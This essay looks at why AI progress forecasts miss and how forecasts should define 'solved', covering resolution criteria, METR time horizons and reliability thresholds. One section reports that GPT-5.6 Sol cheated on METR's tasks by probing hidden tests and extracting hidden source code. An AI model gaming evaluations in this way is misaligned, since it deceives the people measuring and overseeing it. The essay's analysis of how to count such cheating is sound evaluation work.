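AI progress in mathematics has repeatedly surprised forecasters. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

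The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 that included a question on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave an 8.6% chance. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. FRI's 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that the median expert on its current panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

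Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, and the median estimate was that AI would be able to write good Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, in about eight years, or around 2024. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2021 could already write many short functions from a description, though they often needed several attempts.

Such benchmarks are easier to automate than jobs. A program can check a numerical answer or run a piece of code, so developers can train models on large numbers of similar problems, and a model can score well without anyone buying or trusting it. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks while expecting jobs to be automated too soon. Some recent forecasts have also overestimated progress on tasks, as extrapolations of METR's chart predicted faster progress than models made on OpenAI's internal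 tasks.

### What studies of forecasts have found

Individual cases can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail, so researchers have also collected forecasts systematically. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 forecasts put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This pattern would be surprising if forecasters were getting closer to a known date.

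The sample has serious weaknesses. It contains statements that people chose to publish and that the collectors happened to find, and Armstrong and Sotala had to turn vague statements into single dates. Their best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found the error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Most of the later dates had not arrived by 2012, so the study is better evidence of how people forecast than of how accurate they are.

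Luke Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed the history in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that exaggerated expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers had overstated how common they were. Many researchers of the time were more cautious than Simon, and after 1973 few experts expected human-level AI soon. Muehlhauser relied on well-known histories and the forecasts he could find, so his sample isn't representative either.

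*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reviews the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more in any field. Very little of it is usable, because most old forecasts are too vague to score, give no probability, or lack information about how hard the question was. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how accurate long-range AI forecasts usually are.

### Do optimists mistake demonstrations for products?

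A common explanation for failed forecasts is that optimists see a demonstration and think the product is nearly ready. This best fits the self-driving car companies, which had vehicles that drove well most of the time and underestimated the remaining work. But a company's promises also attract investors and staff, so they may not reflect what its engineers believed.

The explanation fits the other cases less well. Dostert organised his demonstration to show that translation was feasible, and he said it couldn't yet handle a book. His mistake was to think that about 100 rules would be enough to translate scientific literature. Simon and Newell had no demonstration of championship chess that could have misled them. Hinton had seen systems that read some images well, but he overlooked the rest of a radiologist's work.

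Some demonstrations have become products quickly. When Google researchers described a new neural translation system in September 2016, the company was already using it to translate Chinese to English. OpenAI and GitHub offered programmers a code-writing assistant in 2021, within months of the first results. Users of both products could tolerate mistakes or correct them easily. So a demonstration is a poor guide to a product's release date mainly when mistakes are serious and hard to catch, as they are in traffic.

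### Which failures people remember

The well-known misses had different causes, though the boundaries are partly a matter of judgment:

| Forecast | Main reason for the miss |
|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Ability absent for any text the program hadn't been prepared for |
| Simon and Newell, 1958, and Simon, 1965 | Ability absent |
| Car companies, 2015 to 2020 | Ability unreliable, with costs and permits adding to the delay later |
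| Hinton, 2016 | Ability adequate for some images but not for the whole job, and adoption slow |

Frey and Osborne don't belong in the table, because they didn't forecast how many jobs would disappear and their two decades end in 2033.

Four famous failures can't show that forecasts of automation usually fail, because they are famous partly because they failed. Successful forecasts soon seem obvious. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and he was off by a year. In 1996, 30 years after the ALPAC report, Hutchins noted that many people still repeated the "failure" of machine translation as fact, although several organisations were using machine translation by then.

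Deadlines also make optimists look worse, because their mistakes come to light sooner. Simon's forecast had clearly failed by 1985, but a forecast that something will take a hundred years can't fail before the hundred years are up unless somebody achieves it. Tournaments such as FRI's avoid much of this problem, because the organisers write down the questions and collect everyone's answers before anyone knows the results.

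## How should a forecast define "solved"?

The two forecasters who bet on whether AI would "process supplier invoices" accepted the same results and still disagreed, because nobody had written down what would count as success. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. For a forecast about AI, they need to specify the tasks, the success rate, the number of attempts, the help people may give, the cost, and whether anyone has to be using the system. Well-known forecasts differ widely on these points, so two people who expect the same progress can give dates many years apart.

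### Six forecasts and their rules

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has two popular questions about general AI. The easier one is about the first "weakly general" system. In an earlier wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the level of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize
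- score 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question is about the first "general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of it on the prediction market Manifold, lists a two-hour Turing test with deliberately difficult questions, the assembly of a model Ferrari by a robot, the MMLU knowledge test, and programming problems like those in job interviews. The system has to pass the Turing test "reliably", but one demonstration is enough, as it is for the model car. It must get 90% of the programming problems right with its first answer.

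The rules can also change while people are forecasting. Manifold's copy of the rules requires an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, includes only the average requirement, so a system that is weak in one subject could fail the first version and pass the second.

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as the point when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told the researchers to "think feasibility, not adoption".

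The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers two further questions, one about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the other about when an AI model will succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "automated coder", which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

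| Forecast | Tasks and required success | Attempts | Human help | Cost limit | Must people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, including 90% on pronouns | Not stated | Not stated | No limit | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Four tests, two of them with a 90% score | One success is enough on two tests; first answer only for code | Not allowed for the robot | No limit | No |
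| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, better than human workers | Not stated | Not allowed | Cheaper than people | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Not stated | Not stated | Five times the cost of human labour | No, but it must be on sale |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour tasks | METR's software tasks, 80% success | Average over single attempts | Not allowed | Not stated | No |
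| AI Futures Project, automated coder | All of the company's coding, as productively as its human coders without AI | As many as the budget allows | None from coders | 5% of the company's computing power | No |

The 90% in the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI definition is a share of tasks, not a success rate. A system has to outperform a very good accountant, but the definition doesn't limit how often it can pay the wrong supplier. The cost limit is also high enough that a system costing four times as much as a person could count as AGI, although few employers would replace anyone with it. AI Impacts' definition would exclude such a system.

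### The same forecasters, different dates

Comparing the same people's forecasts under different definitions is more informative than comparing dates from different groups, because a difference between groups could come from their definitions or from their views on progress.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks and when AGI would arrive. The median expert answered 2030 and 2050, and superforecasters answered 2028 and 2047. The same panel answered both questions, so neither gap can come from one question going to a more optimistic group. AGI is a much harder goal, but a newspaper could report either of the experts' dates as the year they expect AI to "match professionals".

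The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, also assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, the experts' median year for a 75% chance of AGI was 2065. If these were all one person's forecasts, AGI would be as likely as not by about 2057, because 62.5% of an 80% chance is 50%.

On Metaculus in late October 2026, the median was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general system. The three-year gap probably comes largely from the general system's robot requirement and stricter tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires no robot, yet its date is about 20 years later than the one on Metaculus. Passing a few demonstrations is much easier than outperforming professionals in every office job, though the two groups of forecasters may also disagree about progress.

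People don't always answer a forecasting question exactly as it is worded. The AI Futures Project points out that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. AI Impacts defines the second milestone as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. The 69-year gap must therefore come from how researchers pictured the milestones or how the survey asked about them. The researchers also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for a year given a probability or a probability given a year.

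Forecast dates also shift as views on progress change. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The Metaculus median for the first general system was September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's March copy, almost two years later than in October. Both changes are smaller than the 20-year gap between the two dates that one panel gave in a single survey.

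### Milestones that nobody can observe

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines the automated coder clearly, but it is hard to tell when one has arrived. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. No company is likely to face that choice, and a reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached.

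The forecasters first tried to tie the milestone to METR's time horizons. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, wondered whether it required an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. If horizons double every four months, they would reach those two lengths about 41 months apart. By April 2026 he had lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, which at the same doubling rate brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so perhaps a third of the change came from a new view of what the milestone requires. His colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030.

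In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work. It also clarified that its dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress, so a government that slowed AI development could delay the automated coder past those dates without proving the forecast wrong.

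Other forecasts leave the decision to people. Under the rules in Manifold's copy, a vote by the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question, but so can a credible statement by the system's developers, who have an interest in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the majority opinion of its panel. Using a panel avoids a fixed test that developers could train for, but forecasters have to predict what the panelists will think as well as what AI will do.

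### How a counting rule changed the answer

Even a numerical measure can depend on a judgment about what counts. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

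METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose someone had asked in January whether any model would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of June. Based on this model's estimates, the answer would be no under METR's usual rule and yes under the other two. The choice of rule makes as much difference as about 18 months of progress, which is how long it would take to go from 11.3 to 270 hours at four months per doubling.

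Each rule suits a different purpose. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because code that only fools the tests is useless to it. Someone who wants to know whether the model could have solved the task honestly might prefer to exclude those attempts, since they don't show whether it could. But excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the attempts as successes makes little sense for software engineering, though a security tester might regard finding the loophole as an ability in its own right.

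METR considers none of the three figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few attempts can change the estimate greatly. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, fits this conclusion best, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes it as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

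The Forecasting Research Institute's question on eight-hour tasks could run into the same problem. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably in the spring. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, but a new set of tasks can also change the result. A forecast that uses time horizons should therefore name the version of the test, the rule for cheating and the organisation whose figure counts.

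### How far apart are 50%, 80% and 99%?

The required success rate can also change a date by years. Suppose an agent completes half of all eight-hour jobs. To complete 80% of them, its 80% horizon has to grow to eight hours. If horizons grow at a steady rate and the curve of success against task length keeps its shape, the wait is:

- lag = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / stricter horizon)

If the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon and horizons double every four months, the lag between 50% and 80% success is 4 × log₂(5), or about nine months. For 99% success, the ratio between the horizons depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. Under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, where the risk falls during the task, it is 69^(1/0.6), or about 1,160 times as long. The table also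 includes METR's log-logistic curve, with its typical slope of 0.6.

| Curve | Lag to 80% | Lag to 99% | Lag to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Log-logistic | 9 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| Weibull | 11 months | 41 months | 63 months |

If an agent could do half of all eight-hour jobs in January 2027, it would reach 99% in January 2029 under a constant hazard, but not until mid-2030 under the Weibull curve. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement so far could therefore differ by almost a year and a half on when the agent will reach 99%.

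The four-month doubling time may not last. If it returned to seven months, the lag to 80% would grow from nine to 16 months, and the lag to 99% would be between three and a half and six years. Kokotajlo suspected in 2025 that the recent speed-up came from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which companies can't keep expanding at the same pace. But he expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. For that to happen, horizons would have to grow faster and faster, and the lags would shrink.

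The curve may also change shape. So far it has kept much the same shape as models improved, but Ord points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon and only an average 80% one. The one-fifth ratio is therefore a rough guide. Training that targets rare mistakes could bring 99% reliability sooner without lengthening the 50% horizon much.

The constant-hazard figures are probably too optimistic, since Ord has withdrawn that model. The Weibull figures may be too pessimistic for a business that can choose its jobs. If the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on only because the tests mix easy and hard tasks, an agent could reach 99% on the easy ones much earlier than the Weibull figures suggest.

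Some failures don't depend on how long a job is. If an agent always fails on the 2% of jobs that use one supplier's layout, it can't reach 99% on the full set, and a new model with a longer time horizon won't help unless it can also read that layout. If an agent's failures are due to chance, however, a reliable check and one retry can raise its success rate from 90% to 99% immediately.

### Three versions of one question

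"AI can do bookkeeping by 2028" leaves most of its terms undefined, including whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028. The three versions below all use 31 December 2028 and cover companies that receive about 1,000 supplier invoices a month, in whatever mix of clean files, scans and photographs arrives. For the first two, accountants prepare the correct accounts from unpublished records. A month's accounts pass if no more than ten invoices are recorded incorrectly and the closing bank balance matches the bank's statement.

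1. Shown once: will any AI system pass at least one month in up to 100 attempts? Its developers may choose the company and write special instructions, but nobody may help during an attempt. There is no cost limit, and the system need not be on sale.
2. Usually done: will a system that any company can buy pass at least 80 of 100 months on its first attempt, with each month from a different company drawn at random? It may ask each client up to ten questions, as a human bookkeeper would, and it must cost less than a bookkeeper.
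3. Done unchecked: will such a system keep the real accounts of 100 volunteer companies for six months, with an error in fewer than one invoice in 1,000? It may refer up to 2% of invoices to a person, but nobody may check the rest before it enters or pays them. Afterwards, auditors examine 10,000 of those invoices at random, and the answer is yes if they find no more than four errors.

The limit is four errors because, if the true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the auditors would expect ten errors and would find four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A system with a true error rate of one in 3,000 would pass about three times in four.

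The second version allows ten errors a month because requiring perfect months would have made "usually done" harder to meet than "done unchecked". If errors are independent, a system that makes one error per 1,000 invoices would give a company of this size a completely correct month only 37% of the time. To get 80% of months completely right, it could make only one error in about 4,500 invoices.

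A system could pass the second version and still be a bad choice for unattended work. At €500 per undetected error, ten a month would cost the wholesaler about as much as the agent saves. The third version tests whether companies could safely run the agent unattended, but not whether many do. Forecasting bookkeepers' jobs requires a separate question about adoption, such as what share of wholesalers run a system unattended.

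### Which threshold to use

A low threshold for "solved" gives schools, regulators and employers an early warning. If the lags above are roughly right, a 50% success rate comes two to three and a half years before 99%, which leaves them some time to prepare.

A low threshold also makes sense for forecasting misuse when an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt to break into a computer has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The attacker can also easily verify whether a break-in worked. The argument is weaker when a failed attempt alerts the victim, uses up scarce materials or gets the attacker arrested.

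Forecasts of economic effects usually need a higher threshold, at least for work that nobody reviews. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set reliability thresholds an agent must meet before it works unattended, much as aircraft must be certified before entering service. They also found that wrong charges and other financial errors were still common, which is a good reason to require more than 80% in bookkeeping.

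But a high threshold can miss large effects. An agent that gets 95% of invoices right would fail the third bookkeeping question, but with good checks it might let one clerk do the work of several. Some people avoid this problem by defining success in terms of money. METR lists definitions of AGI that depend on economic effects, including one based on $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to verify, but a company could reach that figure with an unreliable product that customers check themselves, or miss it with a reliable one because competitors force prices down.

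Forecasters can learn more by giving a date for each of the three bookkeeping questions. If two forecasters agree on "shown once" but give dates six years apart for "done unchecked", they disagree about how quickly agents become reliable, and results on repeated trials could change their minds. If they already disagree on "shown once", they should look first at what the best systems can do with good elicitation.
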